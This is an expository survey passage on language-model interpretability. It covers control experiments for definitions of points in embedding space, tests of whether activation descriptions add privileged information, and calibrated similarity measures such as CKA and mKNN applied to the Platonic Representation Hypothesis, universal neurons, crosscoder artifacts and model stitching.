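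Greedy decoding could explain some of the oddly specific phrases. It picks the most likely token at every step, so it can produce a sentence that is unlikely as a whole. If the top choice has a probability of 60% at each of 12 steps, the complete sentence has a probability of 0.2%, yet greedy decoding produces it every time. After "a person who is not a member of the", "Church" is a likely next word, and "Church of" has few common continuations. But GPT-4's base model, which received only the empty-string prompt described below, also produced phrases about small round objects and things with holes when it sampled more randomly, so greedy decoding is not the whole explanation.

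The strongest evidence against the map comes from a prompt with no inserted vector, "A typical definition of '' would be '". With the first pair of quotation marks left empty, GPT-J answered "A person who is a member of a group." Pythia 2.8B and 12B gave the definition about non-Mormons, and GPT-2 XL gave one about people outside the clergy and religious orders.

If a model gives the same definition without a vector, that definition is not evidence about the vector's location. The empty string serves as a null baseline. The definitions may be what a model writes when it has to define something it has no useful information about.

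mwatkins took the empty-string result as evidence against the explanation based on normalisation, but the two are compatible. Normalisation could make a distant vector uninformative, and the prompt would then determine what the model writes. Closer to the real tokens, the definitions were sometimes more specific, such as one for a small furry animal from South America. The baseline does not account for those.

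It also does not explain why different models have the same default answers. The models may have learned similar habits for writing definitions, perhaps from shared training text. The shared themes cannot mean that the models put the same thing in the same place, because their random directions do not correspond to one another. One reader got "the set of all functions from X to Y" from Cosmo-1B, a model trained mostly on synthetic text. A single answer is weak evidence, but it is a reason to compare models trained on very different texts.

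An experiment by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggests another reason a model could describe unfamiliar points in familiar words. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, and it switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Later layers may similarly push a random point towards a concept the model already has, and the definition would then describe that concept rather than the original point.

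### Control runs for the semantic void

Several inexpensive experiments could separate these explanations:

- Compare the probability of each definition with and without the inserted vector. If "not a member of the clergy" has a probability of 0.2% in both cases, the vector contributes nothing to it. If the probability rises to 2%, the vector makes it ten times as likely.
- Sample many definitions for each of 50 points at temperature 1, which follows the model's own probabilities, and train a classifier to identify the point from the definition. On new definitions, chance accuracy would be 2%. Higher accuracy would show that the vector affects the text, even if most definitions share a theme.
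- Keep the directions the same but rescale every vector to length 2, like the real tokens. Themes that disappear were probably a result of the unusual lengths.
- Replace the request for a definition with another sentence. One commenter suggested a line of fiction in which a character sees the unknown thing and understands what it is. If the clergy and the small round objects disappear, they belong to the dictionary format.
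- Prevent the later positions from attending to the inserted vector. If the definitions stay the same, no information from the vector reached them.
- Run the same tests on the embeddings of real but rare words. If these also get default definitions, the method is too weak to say much about the points between them.

The classifier's results would support the idea of a map only if it beat chance with vectors of normal length and with several prompts. Nearby points should also get more similar definitions than distant ones. Otherwise, the vectors could affect the text even if the space had no meaningful layout.

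### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

A description of a real activation can be accurate and still reveal nothing about the model. For example, if the input text is a report of a football match and a verbaliser describes the activation as being about a football match, anyone who read the text could have given the same description. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether descriptions contain privileged information, which is information about the model that its input alone does not provide.

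The test gives the same question to a language model that sees the input text but not the activations. On some of the tasks researchers had used to evaluate verbalisation, the activation descriptions provided no apparent advantage over the text. Good scores on those tasks therefore do not show that a method reads anything specific to the model's internals.

Withholding the text from an oracle only partly solves the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text. The answer may then reflect the oracle's reading of the text rather than what the other model had worked out, even though the information came from the activation. In the secret-word game, for example, an oracle that recovered good hints could guess "tree" from them. A fair control would give the hints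 to a model without access to the activations.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found more encouraging results for Qwen3-8B, an open model. The study tested three properties that a text suggests but does not usually state: the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. It had Qwen3-8B predict each property from either the text or descriptions of 4 to 8 activations chosen at random from the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 versions of the question.

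The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen3-8B did not report well when it read the text directly. But that information could have come from the text, since training may have made the verbaliser better at describing writers than the original model is. To test this, a researcher could train another verbaliser in the same way but give it the text instead of the activations. If it did equally well, the advantage would come from the training.

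Researchers would do better to ask the model for facts about itself that cannot be inferred from its input, such as which of two equally plausible answers it is about to give. A control given only the text should then score near chance. Researchers could follow this with a causal test of the described property.

### Structures that may have no human description

Even an ideal verbaliser can only express what its language can describe. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose that models may also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the subset that humans can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are the rest:

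X = M \ H

The proposal includes a mathematical argument that if the model has infinitely many possible internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. Any description is a finite string of symbols, so there are at most countably many descriptions, meaning no more than there are whole numbers. A property can be defined as any set of states, and an infinite set has uncountably many subsets, so there are more properties than descriptions.

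A real model has finitely many states because it stores numbers with limited precision. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has up to 2^65,536 possible states, and N states have 2^N subsets. Every subset therefore has a finite description in principle, but most of these descriptions would be far too long to write down.

This argument establishes very little about trained models. A thermometer with a continuous scale also has uncountably many sets of possible readings, and most of those sets are indescribable, but the thermometer represents no strange concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most subsets of states are not representations, and that whether X contains anything is an empirical question.

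Their argument about search methods is more persuasive. Probes need labels that humans supply, and researchers usually judge SAE latents by whether they can name them. Familiar concepts would therefore dominate the results even if models also used many unfamiliar ones. The Jacobian lens has the same bias, since each of its vectors corresponds to a token.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that meet three conditions: researchers can find the structure reliably in a defined set of contexts, changing it has reproducible effects on the model's computation or behaviour, and attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results. Researchers can check the first two conditions with the seed comparisons and causal tests from earlier sections.

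The third condition is the hardest to interpret, because a description can fail for ordinary reasons. The latents that track characters in a line, for example, look arbitrary one at a time but make sense as parts of one curve. A J-lens readout may be unclear because a concept has no single-token name. Before calling a structure a xeno-representation, a researcher would have to show that it stays obscure even when she examines it alongside related structures and tries several methods of description. Even then, the label would be provisional, because someone might later find a suitable concept.

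## Measuring how alike two models' spaces are

To find out whether separately trained models organise their spaces in the same way, researchers need a similarity score and a null baseline for that score. Some well-known evidence that models grow more alike as they improve largely disappeared once researchers added the baseline.

### Why coordinates cannot be compared directly

Llama-3.1-8B represents a token with 4,096 numbers and Gemma-2-9B with 3,584, so there is no natural way to match them one to one. Two models of the same size have the same problem because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Two versions of a model could behave identically even if every coordinate differed.

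Researchers therefore compare the relations between texts. They run the same n texts through both models and record one activation per text at a chosen layer. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per text in the same order. They then check whether texts that are close together in X are also close together in Y. The same approach works for a vision model and a language model if each row of X comes from an image and the matching row of Y comes from its caption.

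Two spaces always differ in some respects. Wolfram and Schein (2025) point out in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* that the difficulty is choosing which differences to treat as arbitrary. This choice varies between measures.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and shared neighbours

The formulas below assume that each column of X and Y has a mean of zero. For a matrix M, |M| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

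Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|)

CKA equals the cosine between two lists, one for each space, of the dot products between all pairs of texts, including each text with itself. It is 1 if the lists are proportional. Rotating a space or changing its overall scale doesn't affect the score, but stretching it in one direction does.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the points remain after the best possible rotation or reflection:

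d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of |X − YQ|

Q can be any rotation or reflection, and the two spaces must have the same number of dimensions. Unlike CKA, this distance depends on overall scale unless the researcher rescales the points first.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mKNN, uses only the identity of each text's neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k texts closest to text i in X, then

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of (number of texts in both N_X(i) and N_Y(i)) / k

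It ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the more distant texts are arranged.

The three measures can give completely different results. Suppose three models each place four texts at the corners of a rectangle, with each text at the same corner in every model. All the rectangles are 2 units tall, but they are 8 units wide in model A, 2.2 in model B and 1.8 in model C.

| Models | CKA | Procrustes distance | mKNN with k = 1 |
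|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.81 | 5.8 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0 |

In A and B, each text's nearest neighbour is the one directly above or below it, although B is much narrower. C is almost the same shape as B, but its width is less than its height, so every text's nearest neighbour changes. With larger k and many texts, mKNN changes less abruptly, but it still measures something different from the other two measures. All three measures compare whole sets of points, so a high score does not show which direction in one model corresponds to a given feature in the other.

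### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models have different architectures and process different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of a deeper reality.

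The best-known evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the accompanying texts to the language models. For each pair of models, they computed the similarity between all pairs of layers and kept the highest value. This value tended to be higher for language models that were better at predicting web text. The trend appeared both with mKNN, which they introduced, and with global measures such as CKA.

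More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that width and depth can each raise similarity scores even when two spaces have nothing in common.

### Wide spaces look alike by chance

Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with variance 1, in d dimensions each. With unlimited texts, the entries of XᵀY/n would all be zero. With only n texts, each of the d² entries has a random error with a variance of about 1/n, so their squares add up to about d²/n. The squared entries of XᵀX/n add up to about d + d²/n, because the d true variances of 1 come on top of the same sampling error. Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

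CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 texts, two unrelated spaces would get a CKA of 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,024) = 0.8. With 40,960 texts, they would get 0.09.

This happens because random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many more dimensions than texts, so each text has a large dot product with itself and small ones with the others. The two lists of dot products therefore look alike, even though all they have in common is that every text resembles itself.

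The problem remains when two spaces really are similar. Suppose their true CKA, the value that unlimited texts would give, is 0.25. By the same approximation, 1,024 texts in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for unrelated spaces. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of texts, the measured CKA in this kind of example approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the true value.

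Procrustes scores also rise by chance as the number of dimensions grows. Canonical correlation analysis ignores every invertible linear change to a space, which has some appeal because such changes can leave a model's predictions the same. But as the number of dimensions approaches the number of texts, a linear map can fit almost anything, and one version of the method scores close to its maximum even on unrelated data.

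The chance level for mKNN is k/(n − 1), regardless of the models' widths. With k = 10 and 1,024 texts, each text has 1,023 possible neighbours, so two random sets of ten share 100/1,023, or about 0.1, neighbours on average. Dividing by 10 gives a chance score of 0.0098.

Real activations vary mostly in a limited number of directions, so the chance level of CKA is usually lower than d/(n + d). The chance level also varies between models and layers, which is a good reason to measure it instead of relying on the formula.

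### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they often report the score of the best-matching pair. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs of layers. If the scores for unrelated spaces were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with about one for the highest of four.

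The size of this effect depends on how much the score varies by chance. For mKNN with 1,024 texts and k = 10, the standard deviation is about 0.001 if the texts contribute independently, so the best of 768 unrelated pairs would score about 0.013 instead of 0.0098. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which reduces the effective number of comparisons and makes the increase even smaller.

The depth effect adds to the width effect. In simulations with eight times as many dimensions as samples, Gröger and colleagues found that the maximum CKA between unrelated models was clearly higher with 128 layers than with 2. Larger models can therefore appear more similar because they are both wider and deeper, which could produce a trend like the one the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

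### Calibration by shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level directly by shuffling which row of one model is paired with which row of the other. In the image test, this would pair a photograph of a bridge with a text about a composer. Shuffling removes the correspondence between the two models but leaves each model's own space unchanged, including its width, outlier dimensions and clusters.

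The full procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest value, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Recompute every layer pair and keep the highest value again.
3. Repeat this K times, with a new shuffle each time. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 repetitions.
4. Sort the K shuffled values together with T, and find the threshold τ that separates the top 5%. With K = 200, τ is the 191st of the 201 values.
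5. Compute the calibrated score (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the relations between the layers of each model. Repeating the search for the best layer pair after each shuffle is just as important, because when Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth.

Calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.81, while a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.88. The large pair has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, at 0.17 compared with 0.21 for the small pair.

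The method assumes that any text could be swapped with any other. If the sample includes several passages from the same article, for example, the shuffles have to keep those passages together. Otherwise the threshold may be too low.

### What remains of the trend for images and text

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's rank in capability:

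| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN with k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN with k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes result comes from only 48 of the pairs, because that measure takes much longer to calibrate.

After calibration, the trend in the global measures with capability largely disappears, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 remain. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN. The spaces of vision and language models are therefore related on a large scale too, but there is little evidence that this relation gets stronger as language models improve.

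The neighbour results are much more robust. The mKNN trend appeared for all five families of vision models. CLIP learned from captioned images, but DINOv2 learned from images alone, so exposure to text does not explain the whole result. Gröger and colleagues also compared language models with video models and again found that neighbour agreement rose with capability, but only for the larger video models. The smaller ones seemed to limit the agreement regardless of the language model.

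Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It holds that capable models converge on the same local neighbourhoods, meaning that they increasingly place the same items near each other. Two spaces with the same overall geometry also have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not always true, as with models A and B. The Aristotelian hypothesis could therefore be right even if the Platonic one is wrong.

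They also tested whether models agree on how close the neighbours are. For this, they used a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

With a small σ, only very close pairs of texts count. At σ = 0.1, the raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were about 0, and most pairs of models were not significantly more similar than expected by chance. The paper concluded that vision and language models share neighbours but not local distances.

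This test may be too strict to support that conclusion. If activations have length 1, two texts whose activations are 0.5 apart get a similarity of only 0.000004 at σ = 0.1, compared with 1 for a text and itself. That leaves almost nothing to compare except each text's similarity to itself, so the score could be no better than chance even if the models agree on distances.

### Local neighbourhoods or relations in general

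*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the comparison between CKA and mKNN for changing two things at once. CKA covers the whole space and uses numerical values, whereas mKNN covers small neighbourhoods and uses only the identity of the neighbours. If a trend persists under mKNN but not under CKA, the reason could be either the scale or the kind of relation measured.

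To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, the network that connects all n texts with the smallest total length. An algorithm can build this tree by going through all pairs of texts from closest to furthest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups not yet connected.

Suppose a model places four texts along a line, with P at 0, Q at 1, R at 3 and S at 7. P and Q are the closest pair, so they get the first link. Q and R, which are 2 apart, get the next. P and R are 3 apart, but they are already connected through Q, so they get no link. Linking R and S, which are 4 apart, completes the tree.

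A tree always has n − 1 links, and the overlap between two models is the share of links that their trees have in common:

overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

If another model places the texts in the order P, Q, S, R, at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4.5, its tree has the edges PQ, QS and RS. The two trees share PQ and RS, so the overlap is 2/3. For unrelated spaces, the expected overlap is 2/n, where n is the number of texts, or about 0.002 with 1,024 texts. Like the chance level of mKNN, it does not depend on width.

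You et al. applied this measure, with the same calibration, to the same kinds of vision and language models, again in 204 pairs. All pairs had significant overlap, and larger models tended to have more. Across the pairs, tree overlap and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations across the whole space, not only in local neighbourhoods.

However, the close match between the two measures partly follows from how they are defined. A spanning tree always links each text to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link available to that text. Two texts share one link if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in a tree of 1,024 texts must be nearest-neighbour links. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may join nearby texts, but call the tree global because its links together connect the whole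 sample. A stricter test would count only the links between texts that are not among each other's ten nearest neighbours. If larger models also agreed more on those links, the case for convergence beyond local neighbourhoods would be much stronger.

### How closely the distances agree

You and colleagues tested distances more gradually than Gröger and colleagues did. They kept the same neighbours and tree links, but gave each shared one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

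w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two spaces, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that space. The tolerance τ is unrelated to the threshold used in calibration. The smaller τ is, the more closely the distances must match. The table gives the weight of a shared link whose length differs by 10%, and the average share of the original calibrated score that remained.

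| Tolerance τ | Weight for a 10% difference | mKNN score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, because each mismatch lowers them more, so it is more informative to check whether larger models still agree more than smaller ones. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and mKNN was 0.91 without weights, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.29 at τ = 0.0001. The correlation between size and tree overlap fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then to 0.13. Each family contains only three to five models, so individual correlations are imprecise, but tests that accounted for this found a significant decline for both measures. The same was true when the researchers varied the size of the vision model.

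The two scales differed clearly only when the threshold τ was strict. At τ = 0.001, all the model pairs still had significant agreement on neighbours, while 85.3% had it on tree links. At τ = 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% for neighbours and 40.2% for tree links. The patterns were similar when You and colleagues used cosine similarity instead of distance, when they adjusted distances for the local shape of the data, and when they tested 143 pairs of video and language models.

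These results leave open whether models agree on distances. The score keeps 85.6% of its value at τ = 1, as it would if the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by about 17%. That could be meaningful agreement, or it could arise because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. One way to find out would be to compare the mismatch in distance for each shared pair with the mismatch between two unrelated pairs of neighbours.

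Both studies support the claim that better language models share more neighbours with vision models, but neither finds that the models also converge on precise distances. Their conclusions differ on whether the shared relations are only local, and the tree overlap does not settle this. The language models in the image tests all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not extend to much more capable models.

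### Language models compared with one another

Wolfram and Schein compared language models with each other, which none of the results above do. They used 24 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, recorded the activation at the last token after every layer, and computed mKNN with k = 10 for all pairs of layers.

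For a text about training for ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The neighbours covered seemingly unrelated subjects, including a baking show, a Swedish prosecutor and Donald Trump, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. These endings are a plausible reason for the match, since the activations came from the last token.

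The neighbours were different later in the same models. For this text, layer 30 of Llama shared 6 of its 10 neighbours with layer 40 of Gemma, another company's model, but none with layer 10 of Llama.

The same pattern appeared across all the models. In a grid with one model's layers as rows and another's as columns, the highest scores lie near the diagonal, so layers match best at roughly the same relative depth, such as a third of the way through each model. The correspondence is not exact, since layer 10 of Llama's 32 is 31% of the way through and layer 20 of Gemma's 42 is 48%. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one.

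Neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence for the diagonal. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each grid into blocks of 5 × 5 layers and assembled new grids from randomly chosen blocks. This keeps the similarity between neighbouring layers but breaks up the diagonal. For every pair of models, fewer than 0.5% of the new grids had a diagonal pattern as strong as the real grid's.

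This comparison also avoids much of the trouble with width and depth, because the chance level of mKNN does not depend on width and the test uses the whole grid of layer pairs instead of only the best one. It establishes that models from different developers go through a similar sequence of neighbourhoods, but not that larger language models are more alike.

The inputs affect the pattern considerably. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English passages from books and the other the German translations, the agreement was much lower, but a weak diagonal remained even though the models could not simply be matching the same words. With strings of random characters, early and late layers often agreed on the neighbours, but there was no diagonal. These layers mostly grouped strings that ended in the same few characters, such as "Uc". High agreement between two language models can therefore come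 from superficial properties of the input.

For the same reason, a comparison with untrained models would be useful. Shuffling the texts shows that two spaces agree about particular texts, but two untrained networks could also agree about them, because texts that share words get related activations in each. Shared words are a much less likely explanation for agreement between a vision model and a language model, which receive no common input. Between language models, the diagonal is better evidence of learning than the level of agreement, because a match based only on shared words would not obviously favour layers at the same depth. But all 24 models in the study had been trained, so some of the diagonal could still come from how transformers process text before any training.

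## Finding the same feature in different models

The scores in the previous section cannot identify which direction in Llama corresponds to, say, Gemma's feature for plural subjects. A researcher looking for a counterpart can test three things:

- **Activations:** do the two features respond to the same tokens in the same texts?
- **Geometry:** does each feature have the same position relative to the other features of its own model?
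- **Causal role:** does changing each feature have the same effect on its model's behaviour?

Features in two models can match by one criterion but not by another. For example, both models could have a feature that fires on commas in lists, but only one of them might use it to predict the next item.

### Correlating neurons on the same texts

The oldest method is to run the same texts through both models and correlate the activity of individual neurons. This makes more sense for the hidden neurons of an MLP than for the coordinates of the residual stream. An MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating its hidden layer would change its output.

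Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that shared an architecture and training data but started from different random weights. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run 100 million tokens through each model and record the activation of every neuron.
2. For each neuron in the first model, find the neuron in each other model that correlates with it most strongly.
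3. Repeat the search after replacing the neurons of each layer in the other models with random mixtures of them.
4. Subtract the second correlation from the first, and average the result over the four other models. Call the neuron universal if this excess correlation is above 0.5.

The third step is needed because shuffling the tokens would set the threshold far too low. With 100 million tokens, two independent neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.0001, and the highest correlation among 98,304 independent candidates is only about 0.0005. Real neurons easily exceed this because common tokens activate many of them at once. If 1,000 tokens include 50 commas and 50 other punctuation marks, a neuron that fires on commas and one that fires on all punctuation have a correlation of 0.69, although they detect different things.

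Each random mixture is a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer. It responds to the same common tokens as the layer but doesn't correspond to any individual neuron. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.75 and the best mixture has 0.40, the excess is 0.35, which is too low for the neuron to count as universal.

By this definition, about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally responded very strongly, for example to a particular letter, to medical text or to any token that follows a comma.

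These conditions make matches easier to find, so models with different architectures or training data would probably share fewer neurons. Models with a low share of universal neurons could still have the same features. Under superposition, a feature is spread over many neurons, and two models could represent the same feature with different combinations of them.

The correlations show only that the neurons' activations match. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds a causal comparison by setting universal neurons and other neurons to zero. This can test whether universal neurons matter more than others. To show that two matched neurons have the same role, a researcher would have to remove each from its own model and compare the effects.

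### Matching sparse autoencoder latents

SAE latents can replace neurons in the same procedure. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues paired latents from different language models by the correlation of their activations, then compared how the paired decoder vectors were arranged in each model. The arrangements were more similar than with random pairings, which is evidence that the latents match in geometry as well as in activations.

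Common tokens cause the same problem for latents as for neurons. Even networks with random weights yield latents for single words, so a strict null baseline would match latents between untrained copies of the two models, using the same texts and the same search.

When two dictionaries describe the same space, for example because one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a researcher can also match latents by cosine similarity. For a given direction, the best of m random directions in n dimensions has a cosine of about

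√(2 ln m / n)

With 16,384 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, the best match expected by chance is √(2 × 9.70 / 2,304) = 0.09. If the vectors mostly varied within 100 dimensions, this would rise to about 0.4.

Cosines between vectors from models with different coordinates mean nothing until the researcher has fitted a map from one space to the other. The fitted map can make unrelated vectors look similar, because a linear map from 2,304 dimensions can fit up to 2,304 random pairs of vectors perfectly. The cosines are therefore only informative for pairs left out of the fit.

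Failing to find one model's feature in another is weak evidence that the models differ, because even two SAEs trained on the same model shared only 42% of their latents in Paulo and Belrose's test.

### One dictionary for two models

Instead of training two dictionaries and matching them afterwards, researchers can train one for both models. The best-known method is the crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single list of strengths f. It then uses this list to rebuild each model's activation with a separate set of vectors:

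activation of model A ≈ sum over j of f(j) × a(j) + constant

activation of model B ≈ sum over j of f(j) × b(j) + constant

Latent j therefore has one strength but two directions, a(j) and b(j). Universal SAEs, which researchers have used to compare vision models, also use a shared list of strengths, but they compute it from one model's activation at a time. Those strengths must then reconstruct the activations of all the other models.

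Researchers often use crosscoders to find out what changed when a developer turned a base model into a chat model. If a latent is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, its base vector should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the usual measure, which compares the lengths of the two vectors:

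Δ = ½ × (1 + (|chat vector| − |base vector|) / the longer of the two lengths)

Δ is 0.5 if a latent's chat and base vectors have equal length, and 1 if the base vector is zero. If the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.5, Δ is 0.75. Researchers call latents with Δ above 0.9 "chat-only".

### Features that only seem to belong to one model

A chat-only latent can represent something that is also present in the base model, because the original crosscoder penalises the length of both vectors. Its sparsity penalty for latent j is

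λ × f(j) × (|a(j)| + |b(j)|)

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which this penalty can invent a difference.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. With f = 1 and λ = 0.5, keeping the base vector at its full length adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the penalty, while setting it to zero adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error. Training therefore removes the base vector, and a concept that is merely weaker in the base model appears to be absent from it.

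In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1 at strength 2. Ignoring λ, one shared latent has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and a separate chat-only and base-only latent have a combined penalty of 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so training doesn't favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine of 1, which is what decoupling would produce.

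To detect false chat-only latents, they take the latent's chat vector d and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β = the value that minimises the sum over texts of |β × f(text) × d − base activation|²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the latent describes only the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that it describes both equally well. To separate the two causes, they repeat the test on the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and on the part it missed. A decoupled concept shows up in the reconstructed part because other latents have captured it, while a shrunken concept shows up in the part the crosscoder missed.

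Minder and colleagues applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2b. The original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed. To fix this, they replaced the length penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. A shared latent counts once towards the limit and a decoupled pair counts twice, so training favours the shared latent. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. Some fired when a user stated something false or asked the model about its own experiences, and about 40% fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

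BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK favours it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in just one model. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias and found more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling.

Their causal test added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. They ranked the new crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents by Δ. Near the start of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking by the β ratios identified the useful latents, but ranking by Δ did not.

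These latents therefore account for part of the difference in behaviour between the two models. Over whole responses, however, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild had at least as much effect as the part it rebuilt. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new situations.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models from different families. Its crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A only, latents for model B only and shared latents. A comparison of a Qwen and a Llama model revealed a Qwen-only feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism.

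The division is fixed in advance, so Llama may still have a feature whose latent is in the Qwen-only part. The β test can't check this directly because it requires both models to have the same coordinates. A researcher could instead train a probe for the same concept on Llama's activations.

### Fitting a map between two spaces

Stitching connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a simple map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps of the form

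activation in B ≈ (activation in A) × P + b

where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. They trained one map in each direction to minimise the squared error, and added a penalty to make the two maps undo each other. The test is to run a text through the early layers of A, apply the map and let B's remaining layers predict the next token. The table gives the prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions.

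| Small model A and larger model B | A alone | B alone | A stitched into B | B stitched into A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' predictions as close to those of the originals. This is fair for GPT-2, where the small model stitched into the larger one does almost exactly as well as the small model alone. But the stitched Gemma model has a loss of 3.28, which is worse than that of either original model. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, compared with about 11 for a loss of 2.36.

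Mapping an activation from the small model to the large one and back raised the loss by less than 1%, but this is not evidence that the models share features. A linear map from a smaller space to a larger one can be undone exactly as long as it loses no dimensions, even if the larger space belongs to a random network.

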